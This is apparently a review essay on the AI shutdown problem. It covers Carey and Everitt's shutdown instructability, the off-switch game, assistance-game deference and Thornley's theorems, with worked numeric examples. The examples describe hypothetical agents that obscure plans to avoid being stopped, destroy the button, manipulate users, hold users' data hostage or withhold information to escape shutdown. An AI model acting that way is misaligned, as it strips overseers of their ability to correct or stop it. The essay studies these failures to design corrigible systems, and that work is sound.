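The agent's policy can influence the operator as well as its actions can, if the operator inspects the policy in advance to decide whether to press the button. In another invented example, a plan is worth 12 to the agent if it runs to the end and 0 if the operator stops it. The operator reads the plan and stops it half the time. The agent can instead adopt a version so obscure that the operator never stops it, though this lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Both versions begin with the same action, so blocking the path from that action to the button makes no difference. The agent chooses the obscure version because it is worth 11, while the clear one is worth 6 on average.

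Intervening on the request does remove this incentive, because it cuts every link into the request, including the one through the operator's reading. The clear version then scores 12 + 0 and the obscure one 11 + 0. But the inspection may affect other things, such as whether the operator gives the agent any work. The operator might also test the agent on a simulated button first. Intervening on the real button doesn't change the simulated one, so the agent's response to the test still affects its prospects.

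This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor examines an agent before the agent chooses and sets the rewards based on the predicted choice. *A shutdown problem proposal* also relies on interventions, and a respondent in its discussion accepts that the scheme probably shares the usual failures of causal decision theory in such cases. The respondent suggests intervening on all simulated instances of the button together. Doing so would require specifying what counts as an instance.

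Taylor's earlier post, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, deals with the operator's reaction differently. It keeps the reaction in the calculation but doesn't let the agent count on changing it. If B is the state of the button, an alternative policy π′ scores

v_π(π′) = Σ_b P(B = b | π) × E[U | do(B = b), π′].

The probabilities of a button press come from the agent's actual policy π, so they can reflect an operator who has read π. These probabilities stay fixed while the agent compares alternative policies, and π is optimal if no alternative scores higher than π.

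*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* applies the rule for a single choice to a game with four actions. The agent can make ten paperclips, shut down at once, destroy the button and make nine paperclips, or press the button itself and then shut down. Making ten paperclips leads the operator to press the button, while shutting down at once or destroying the button leads to no press. If the button is not pressed, utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, utility is 10 for having shut down at once, 5 for having pressed the button and shut down, and 0 for the other two actions.

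No single action is optimal here. If the agent plans to shut down at once, nobody will press the button, and with the button held unpressed it would do better to make ten paperclips. If it plans to make ten paperclips, somebody will press the button, and with the button held pressed it would do better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random, with equal chances. Each action then has an expected score of 5 under the rule, but the actual score is always 0, because the agent either shuts down when nobody has asked or makes paperclips and provokes a press. The rule removes the incentive to destroy the button, which would actually have scored 9, but the agent never gets the 5 that the rule assigns to its plan.

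A policy-level comparison avoids the illusion by holding the agent's policy fixed and varying the human. Carey and Everitt formalise one such proposal, Alexander Turner's non-obstruction. For each variation on a stated list, they replace both the human's utility function and the human's rule for deciding whether to request shutdown, then check that the human still does at least as well as with the agent off. Turner has also proposed measuring how far people can still change the agent's policy.

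Unlike do(H = 0), a new rule for the human lets the request depend on what the human sees, so a press still carries information. If the operator presses exactly when the pump fails, the safe pump is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 with flushing and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 without it. The comparison favours flushing, whereas causal indifference rejects it.

The test can also handle an operator who reads the policy, because it depends on the result and not on how the agent influenced the operator. Suppose that the plan above benefits some operators by 4 and harms others by 6, and that shutdown is worth 0 to both. An operator who would be harmed stops the clear version and gets 0, but lets the obscure version run and gets −6, so the obscure policy fails the test.

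The test requires someone to supply the human's utility and the list of variations. It also examines only consequences, so an agent that searched for a way to mislead its operator and found none could pass. It is better suited to judging a finished policy than to serving as an agent's objective. If the agent instead chose the whole policy that maximised its own normal utility, it would regain the original incentive to block the button.

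Carey and Everitt's definition combines all three approaches. It defines obedience with an intervention, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so it also covers shutdown requests that would never arise in ordinary use. They defend this strictness by arguing that even occasional disobedience in such cases would leave possible worlds in which the human is harmed by failing to control the agent. A weaker version requires only that the agent never keeps running after a shutdown request, and a chatbot could meet that condition by preventing anyone from asking. Vigilance conditions on what the human can observe, since people have to decide on the evidence they have. Obedience and vigilance are both defined relative to the agent's actual policy, including what it would do later, so a human who knows more about that policy can stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

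## What is shutdown instructability?

Carey and Everitt call an agent's policy shutdown instructable if the agent stops when the human asks, the human asks whenever stopping is needed, and stopping does no harm. Such a policy gives the human at least a neutral level of utility on average. They wanted a definition strong enough to support a proof but still close to the informal account of corrigibility.

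### The causal model

The model has five main variables, in causal order:

D₁ ⇢ H ⇢ D₂ ⇢ S ⇢ U

- D₁ is the agent's first decision, such as how the chatbot shapes the conversation.
- H is the human's request, where H = 0 asks the agent to shut down.
- D₂ is the agent's second decision, its response to the request.
- S records whether the agent and any agents it has created have stopped, where S = 0 means that they have.
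- U is the human's utility.

A dashed arrow means that one variable influences the next, perhaps through others that the diagram leaves out. A particular shutdown problem can contain further variables and arrows, such as an arrow from D₁ directly to U.

Every variable except the two decisions has a fixed function that determines its value from its causes and random noise. The agent's policy supplies the functions for those two decisions, and each can use only what the agent observes at that point. Once the policy is set, one can calculate what would have happened if a single variable had been different. U_{S=0} is the utility the human would have had in the same circumstances if something had stopped the agent. The agent's first decision stays the same in this calculation, so U_{S=0} reflects any damage the agent had already done or set up.

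The model covers one request, but it can also describe a long interaction if, at each moment, D₂ stands for the agent's current decision and D₁ for all its earlier ones.

D₂ and S are separate variables because an agent's decision about whether to stop does not always determine whether it actually stops. If the chatbot has started copies of itself that ignore requests, it may close its own window when asked, but S is not 0 while the copies keep talking. Similarly, the agent that wrote unstoppable software for construction machinery cannot halt the machines, whatever it does at D₂. Conversely, somebody who pulls the plug on a robot makes S = 0 regardless of what the robot decides.

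The model does not define what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt suggest that an agent that shuts down would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy π is obedient if

P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

An agent that is asked to stop must therefore stop with certainty, along with everything it has created. This excludes the chatbot that opens a new window. If S records whether the agent has stopped by a given time, the definition also excludes a chatbot that stops only after a delay. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, under which an agent may resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

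Obedience is no help if the agent can keep the human from asking. The second condition therefore concerns the human. Let x be everything the human's request can depend on, such as what they have seen of the conversation and how they feel about it. The human is vigilant if

E^π[U | x] < E^π[U_{S=0} | x] implies H = 0.

The left side of the inequality is the human's expected utility without intervention, and the right side is their expected utility if the agent stops. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever stopping is better, though they may also ask when it isn't. The policy ensures vigilance if the human is vigilant with probability one.

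Both expectations use the agent's real policy and the true probabilities, whatever the human believes. Suppose the chatbot tells every user that the conversation is good for them, when on average it harms them. The message carries no information because every user receives it. If a user trusts it and stays, that user is not vigilant, and the chatbot has failed to ensure vigilance.

An agent could still satisfy both conditions by making itself too costly to switch off. Suppose the chatbot persuades a writer to keep the only copies of their manuscripts inside it, and shutting it down would delete them. Continuing the conversation is worth −3 to the writer and losing the manuscripts is worth −5. The writer has no reason to ask for a shutdown, so they count as vigilant, and the chatbot would obey if they did ask. But they are worse off than if they had never met it. Carey and Everitt exclude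 this agent by requiring caution:

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The chatbot with the manuscripts fails because −5 is below zero. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* summarizes the definition and gives juggling dynamite as an example of what caution forbids, since switching off the juggler would cause a disaster.

Caution depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding 10 to every outcome's utility would leave obedience and vigilance unchanged but could make an incautious agent cautious. Carey and Everitt treat zero as a neutral level, which designers could set at, for example, how well the user would do without the chatbot. The formula also averages over all situations, so it is weaker than their description of a cautious agent as one that "can always be shut down without disutility". If shutdown is worth 7 to half of the users and −5 to the other half, the average is 1 and the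 agent counts as cautious, even though half of its users are in the writer's position.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. It is weakly shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and satisfies

P^π(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

instead of full obedience. This weaker formula covers only requests that actually occur. Suppose a user enjoys every conversation and never asks the chatbot to stop, but the chatbot would ignore them if they did. It can be weakly shutdown instructable, because no request ever goes unanswered. It is not fully shutdown instructable, because do(H = 0) supposes a request that this user would never make.

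### The chatbot in numbers

Carey and Everitt turn the chatbot example into a model small enough to work through by hand. A fair coin decides whether the user values the conversation (L = 1) or would be better off without it (L = 0). The chatbot chooses whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). A user who has not been manipulated asks for what they want, so H = L. Manipulation reverses the request, so H = 1 − L. The chatbot then decides whether to continue, and its decision settles whether it stops. The user's utility is

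U = S × (2L − 1),

which is 1 if a conversation they value continues, −1 if one they would be better off without continues, and 0 if the chatbot stops.

Under the policy that Carey and Everitt call respect-obey, the chatbot does not manipulate the user and sets S = H. Half of the users value the conversation, let it continue and get a utility of 1. The other half ask the chatbot to stop and get 0. The expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/2.

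Under their manipulate-invert policy, the chatbot reverses the user's request and then does the opposite of what the user asks. A user who wants to leave is manipulated into saying "continue", and the chatbot stops. A user who wants to stay says "stop", and the chatbot continues. Since the two reversals cancel and manipulation has no cost of its own in this model, the expected utility is again 1/2. The same calculation for three other policies gives the rest of this table:

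| Manipulates? | Response to the request | Obedient? | Human vigilant? | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Follows it | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Yes | Does the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Yes | Follows it | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| No | Always continues | No | Yes | 0 |
| No | Always stops | Yes | Yes | 0 |

All five policies are cautious, because stopping is always worth 0. Manipulate-invert fails only obedience, because the chatbot continues if something sets the request to "stop". Its manipulated users still count as vigilant, because the formula compares shutdown with what would really happen. The chatbot was going to stop for the users who wanted to leave, so they lose nothing by failing to ask. This policy is shutdown aligned, meaning that it shuts down whenever that is better for the human, whether or not they asked.

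The manipulative chatbot that follows requests shows why obedience needs vigilance. It does what users say, but it manipulates those who want to leave into saying "continue", which gets them −1, and those who want to stay into saying "stop", which gets them 0.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that picks, from the policies satisfying all three conditions, the one that does best at the agent's own task. If the chatbot's task is to continue as many conversations as possible, it would do best by ignoring every request, but the algorithm rules this out. Respect-obey continues half of the conversations and always stopping continues none, so the algorithm picks respect-obey. But the designers would need the human's true utility function to run the algorithm.

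### Why the human comes out ahead

A policy has net benefit if E^π[U] ≥ 0. Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy has it. They sum over two groups of observations, those where the human would do better with a shutdown and those where they would not. Obedience and vigilance together leave the first group empty, so the proof can be shortened:

1. Suppose that for some observation x that has a positive probability, E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x].
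2. The policy ensures vigilance, so on observing x the human requests a shutdown.
3. The policy is obedient, so the agent shuts down. (Obedience concerns requests set by intervention. But an agent certain to stop when something outside sets the request also stops when the human makes the same request for their own reasons.)
4. Since the agent shuts down anyway, forcing it to shut down would change nothing. The two expectations in step 1 are therefore equal, which contradicts the assumption that one is smaller. No such x exists.
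5. It follows that E[U | x] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | x] for every observation x with positive probability. Averaging over these observations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
6. The policy is cautious, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, and therefore E[U] ≥ 0.

Obedience and vigilance are enough to establish step 5, that the human does at least as well as with the agent shut down. For the writer with the manuscripts, this means that −3 is better than −5. Caution is also needed to bring the result up to zero.

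Step 3 uses only requests that the human actually makes, so weak shutdown instructability is enough for net benefit. Full obedience matters if the human's wishes might change, and the definition's connection to non-obstruction depends on it.

The converse of the theorem is false. Manipulate-invert has net benefit without being shutdown instructable, and so does the chatbot that always continues, whose gains and losses cancel out. A shutdown instructable agent can still be useless, since the chatbot that always stops satisfies all three conditions.

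No physical switch works with probability one, and no person is perfectly attentive. The proof still gives a useful bound when obedience or vigilance occasionally fails. Let ε be the total probability that the human fails to make a needed request or that the agent ignores one, and let K be the most that the human can then lose compared with shutdown. Every other case is at least as good as shutdown on average, so

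E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] − εK.

If such failures affect one conversation in a thousand and each does at most 100 units of harm, they lower the guaranteed level by at most 0.1. If each could do a million units of harm, the same failure rate could lower it by 1,000. The more damage an agent could do, the more closely it must therefore meet the conditions.

### Comparison with the four informal criteria

Soares and colleagues' first criterion was that an agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. Obedience is stricter about shutdown, because it requires the shutdown to succeed, but it doesn't cover alteration, since the only request in the model is to stop. Carey and Everitt expect a solution for shutdown to be a large part of a solution for other corrections, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist what its operators do next.

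The third criterion concerns safety measures that break. If H is the person's push on the button and a wire has come loose, the agent is not obedient unless it repairs the wire or ensures that the push stops it some other way. Soares and colleagues asked only for a tendency to repair or report the breakage. But obedience protects only what the request needs to take effect, so an agent could leave a spare button broken as long as the main one worked.

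The fourth criterion concerns created agents, which the formal definition covers through S. An agent has not shut down until the agents it created have also shut down, so an obedient agent cannot leave machines running that ignore the button. The informal criterion also requires each new agent to be corrigible itself. Under the formal definition, a created agent could mislead people about other matters, provided that it stopped on request and the three conditions still held for the whole arrangement.

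Shutdown instructability differs most from the second criterion, which forbids attempts to manipulate or deceive, because it contains no such ban. It requires only that the human still asks for a shutdown when they need one, however the agent has influenced them. The contest summary argues that this is a better target than non-manipulation, because vigilance and obedience together ensure that the agent shuts down when it needs to.

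Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. For example, an agent might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human need not ask it to stop as long as the cure outweighs the harm. An agent might also manipulate someone into being vigilant. It can influence a person's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown.

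They also hold that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This is too strong for withheld information, because vigilance is defined relative to the information the human has. Suppose a conversation is worth 3 to half of the users and −1 to the rest, and only the chatbot knows which users are which. If it tells them, the second half leave and the average is 1.5. If it keeps quiet, every user can expect 1 from staying and 0 from shutdown, so everybody stays and counts as vigilant. The chatbot has then avoided every shutdown that telling users would have led to, and it still satisfies all three conditions. Vigilance does exclude silence that leaves people in a conversation that is worse than shutdown on average.

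### Why the definition needs a particular human

Vigilance depends on how the human reacts, so the same policy can be shutdown instructable with one person but not another. Suppose the respect-obey chatbot meets a user who never asks it to stop, regardless of what they want. It doesn't manipulate this user and would obey any request, but if the user would be better off leaving, they stay and get −1. The user is not vigilant, so the chatbot is not shutdown instructable with them. If it can't find out what the user wants or prompt them to speak up, the only shutdown instructable policy is to stop every time.

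This is difficult for the agent, which has to ensure that even careless people are vigilant. But it makes the definition more general than one that assumes a rational human. The off-switch game models the human as at least approximately rational, while Carey and Everitt allow any rule for turning observations into requests.

Somebody also has to be available to make the request. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that constant supervision may be impractical, and they mention several ways to help a supervisor stay vigilant, such as training an agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail or having AI advisers debate whether a plan is good. The definition sets the standard for such methods but does not show that any of them meets it. In the later thesis, Carey writes that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, particularly of how to give an AI system an incentive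 to provide all the information its overseer needs.

The three conditions also differ in how far designers can secure each one separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method that makes an agent shut down on request, but whether the agent keeps the human informed and makes shutdown harmless still depends on its original goal. An agent built this way could obey every shutdown request and still not be shutdown instructable with any human, if its original goal gave it no reason to tell them what they needed to know.

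## When does an uncertain agent leave its off switch alone?

An agent whose goal is the human's own utility has a reason to listen to the human if it doesn't know exactly what that utility is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference this way. Its agent leaves its off switch alone because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows that the agent's plan is bad for them. The agent gets no reward for shutting down and follows no rule that it must obey, but it uses the person's action as evidence about its plan, which a causally indifferent agent would not do.

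The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework whose models are also called assistance games. In CIRL, a human and a machine share one utility function, but only the human knows it, so the machine has to infer it from what the human does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable method for solving assistance games, in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

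### The value of waiting

The agent moves first. It has an action in mind whose utility to the human is U, and it can do one of three things:

- Act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Wait, which means announcing the action and letting the human decide. This yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if they switch the agent off.

The human knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. Let G be the expected gain, E[max(U, 0)], which is the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Let L be the expected loss, E[max(−U, 0)]. Acting is then worth G − L. A rational human allows the action only if U is at least zero, so waiting is worth G. The value of waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

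Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

This incentive to leave the off switch alone is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

Suppose the action is worth +6 or −4 with equal chance. Then G is 3 and L is 2. Acting yields 1, switching off yields 0 and waiting yields 3, so the agent waits.

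Waiting helps the agent only if the human's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would yield 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while acting would yield 1. The agent must also already be pursuing the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem in itself.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

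0.5 × (1 − e) × 6 + 0.5 × e × (−4) = 3 − 5e.

Acting still yields 1, so the agent defers only while e is at most 0.4. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that covers any belief about U and lets the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. With a single error rate, waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL. An agent that would otherwise act therefore waits only while e is at most L/(G + L). The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident:

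| Chance that the action is worth +6 rather than −4 | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.4 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 5.9 | 5.94 | 0.7% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

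Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choice follows U. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the second term dominates, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

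Designers could make the agent defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this reduced the agent's value to the human, and the loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

One defence of an agent that stops deferring is that the human benefits. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a longer interaction in which the human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human is imperfect, a robot that correctly infers the human's preferences does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right.

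Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts that such disobedience can be rational but denies that this is an adequate defence of the scheme. In Neth's example, a digital assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is sure to reflect her preferences. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob books without asking. This is reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and they now have to specify the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that even rare failures to defer can matter, because an agent might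 make an irreversible change, such as turning the sky orange.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested some errors of this kind in simulation. Their robot assumes that the human's utility depends on certain features of an action. If the robot's list includes irrelevant features, it is more obedient than it should be but still outperforms a robot that obeys every order. If the list leaves out features the human cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than the robot that always obeys. They therefore recommend erring towards too many features. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying.

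Carey objects that the check relies on the same model that may be faulty. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as "a". The human orders the good action every time, and the robot concludes that it predicted every order correctly. After the trial period it performs the bad action forever, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

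Carey's main example is a sign error in the agent's code. An action is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One agent in ten has this error and calculates 54 where the true value is −50. An order to shut down may convince this agent that it is in the second kind of case, but that only makes the action look better. No evidence about the human's preferences can persuade it to shut down, because it considers only two possible values for the action, 2 and 54, and both are better than shutting down. The human can expect an overall loss whatever orders they give.

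If the designers instead hard-code the agent to stop when told, the human can order the safe action first and shut down any agent that disregards the order. Nine in ten agents are sound and yield 1, while the faulty one yields 0, so the average is 0.9. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, not on everything the agent believes being correct. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if the rest of its design contains errors. Carey thinks a CIRL agent could meet these conditions but does not construct one.

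### When there is nothing left to learn

In the basic game, the agent can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then choose. If the human in the first example errs 10% of the time, waiting yields 2.5. An agent that could block the switch and find out U for certain by studying the human would get 3 minus any utility lost by studying, so it would block the switch if that loss were less than 0.5.

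*Updated deference* turns this into a general objection. An agent that defers because people know more about its goal can usually do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal on its own. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Designers might try to limit what the agent learns by making it believe that human behaviour reveals little about the goal, but this would also remove its reason to treat a shutdown request as evidence.

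Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off. Allowing the shutdown might be best if the AI had to choose between the other two products at once, but it can do better by staying on, finding out which one people want and filling the world with it.

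Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, replied that this AI starts with absurd beliefs, which assign zero probability to everything people really want. He argued that an AI with broad enough beliefs would keep converging on the truth. Even if its final utility function differed slightly from the true one, people might still get 99.9% of what was possible, far more than they could achieve unaided. Russell also argued that "stay on and keep observing" is itself an action, so the agent should ask permission for that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

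Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, answered that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle far from human values. The agent stops deferring once it expects that no further evidence is worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

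If Russell is right about the initial beliefs, an agent that has finished learning may still stop when it should. Carey and Everitt prove a result of this kind for agents that know what the human values and what they have observed. But such an agent is safe because its goal is right. Designers want an off switch mainly in case the goal is wrong, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies then.

Deference can also fail before the agent has learned everything, because the game has more rounds to play. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, gives an example with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The agent proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down. The agent infers that the first action is bad, but the second might be useful in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and does nothing until it can propose the second. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving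 the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational human then orders a shutdown only if neither action is worth taking, so the agent has no reason to refuse.

They also drop the assumption that asking takes none of the human's time or attention. In the first example, waiting is worth 2 more than acting, so the agent would act without asking if the question used up more than 2 worth of the human's time and attention. Freedman and Gleave note that the agents in their examples usually pause or gather information and seldom carry out a plan the human has rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A commenter on their post disputes that CIRL agents are close to corrigible, arguing that people can correct such an agent's beliefs about its goal but not how it forms them.

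### When each side has private information

The human in the original game knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a rational human and a shared payoff. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

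| System version (only the human sees it) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The best the human can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This yields (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the pair can achieve. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

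Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant has observed, or if the assistant can tell them all of it. One might expect that informing the human partway would at least increase deference. A second example shows that it can do the opposite. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| System version | Code A | Code B |
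|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit, they refuse on both 1.0 and 1.1. Asking about code A then gives up a gain of 1 but avoids a loss of 2, so the assistant asks about both types. If the human sees the full version number, they agree on 1.1, because the gain from code B there is larger than the loss from code A. Asking about code A no longer avoids the loss of 2 and still gives up the gain of 1, so the assistant runs code A without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers less. Giving the assistant a slightly larger set of possible messages can have the same effect. In the most extreme construction, adding one message to that set takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

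Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown can be a concern even when both players maximise the human's payoff, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what the human cares about. They also consider a human who doesn't take into account what the assistant's decision to ask reveals. Better information can then make the outcome worse, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep this human less informed. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi avoids the dependence on who knows what by ranking deference above usefulness.

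### What kind of reasoner defers?

Neth also questions the comparison with free information. The theorem, which I. J. Good published in 1967, applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by conditioning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Designers might want a machine to be cautious in this way, since many people are. An agent may also doubt that it will update correctly, because exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that even a small probability of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse information in some situations.

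Neth sees a dilemma here for attempts to prove that AI is beneficial. Strong assumptions about how an agent reasons support interesting guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little. Neth leaves open whether assumptions between these extremes would avoid both problems.

Even an agent that always values information might not defer, because deferring also means giving up the choice. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, letting Alice decide is worth slightly less than 40 to Rob. Hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

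## Can rational preferences allow shutdown?

The off-switch game assumes that the agent is trying to serve the human. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, assumes nothing about the agent's goal and asks what follows if its preferences are merely consistent in ordinary ways. The task is to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button.
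2. It does not try to prevent or cause a press.
3. Otherwise it pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that an agent competent enough to meet the third condition will often violate the second. The theorems cover a wider class of agents than the proofs of Soares and colleagues, which dealt with expected-utility maximisers. They also concern how these agents will behave, as well as what they stand to gain.

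### Why a preference about the outcome leads to interference

In the first theorem the agent has three options: try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. These options change only the probability of a press and have no effect on what follows it. Thornley calls a full sequence of states and actions a trajectory, and a set of possible trajectories with their probabilities a lottery. The theorem makes six assumptions:

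1. Whether the agent prefers one lottery to another does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to get or choose next.
3. It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. Moving probability between things it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
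6. It prefers one thing to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

After the button is pressed, the agent's future is the same whichever option it took, except for the record of what it did to the button. By the third and fourth assumptions, this record doesn't matter to the agent, so it can treat every future with a press as one outcome, P, and every future without a press as another, U. Looking one step ahead, each option is a gamble between P and U. By the sixth assumption, the agent prefers the gamble with the highest chance of the outcome it prefers, so it tries to prevent a press if it prefers U to P and to cause one if it prefers P to U.

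Suppose that U is worth 10 to the agent and P is worth 4:

| Option | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The agent prevents the button press, and would still do so if that reduced its utility by any amount less than 2.4. If the two utilities were swapped, it would cause a press. The theorem requires only a preference between U and P, not numerical utilities. It doesn't apply to an agent that has no such preference.

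A stronger requirement is that the agent strictly prefers leaving the button alone to either preventing or causing a press. In a 2021 post, Turner argued that one formalisation of corrigibility conflicts with the standard axioms of expected utility, and the table shows how a conflict of this kind arises. A coin toss between preventing and causing a press gives a 0.5 chance of a press, the same as leaving the button alone. The value of leaving it alone is therefore the average of the values of the other two options, (9.4 + 4.6)/2 = 7. Since an average can't exceed both numbers, leaving the button alone is never strictly the best option, whatever the values of P and U, and it ties with the other two only if P and U are worth the same.

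This argument assumes that the agent gets utility only from outcomes. An agent that also lost 3 units of utility whenever it interfered with the button would leave it alone, but this aversion would violate Thornley's third assumption. Thornley doubts that training could reliably produce such an aversion, partly because an agent that has learned not to block access to the button might still build a decoy. Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties for the same reason. The aversion may also be too weak, because after training the agent could encounter a far larger opportunity than any before.

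### Why useful agents usually have such a preference

The second theorem concerns how often an agent can lack a preference between two outcomes. It keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds completeness, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers exactly the same lotteries to X as to Y, and it ranks exactly the same lotteries below X as below Y.

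In Thornley's example, an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and for a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between five facts in a short trajectory and five in a long one, it must prefer the short trajectory with five to the long one with four. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere. The compensation formula avoids this by changing the compensation as the agent's options change, which violates the first assumption.

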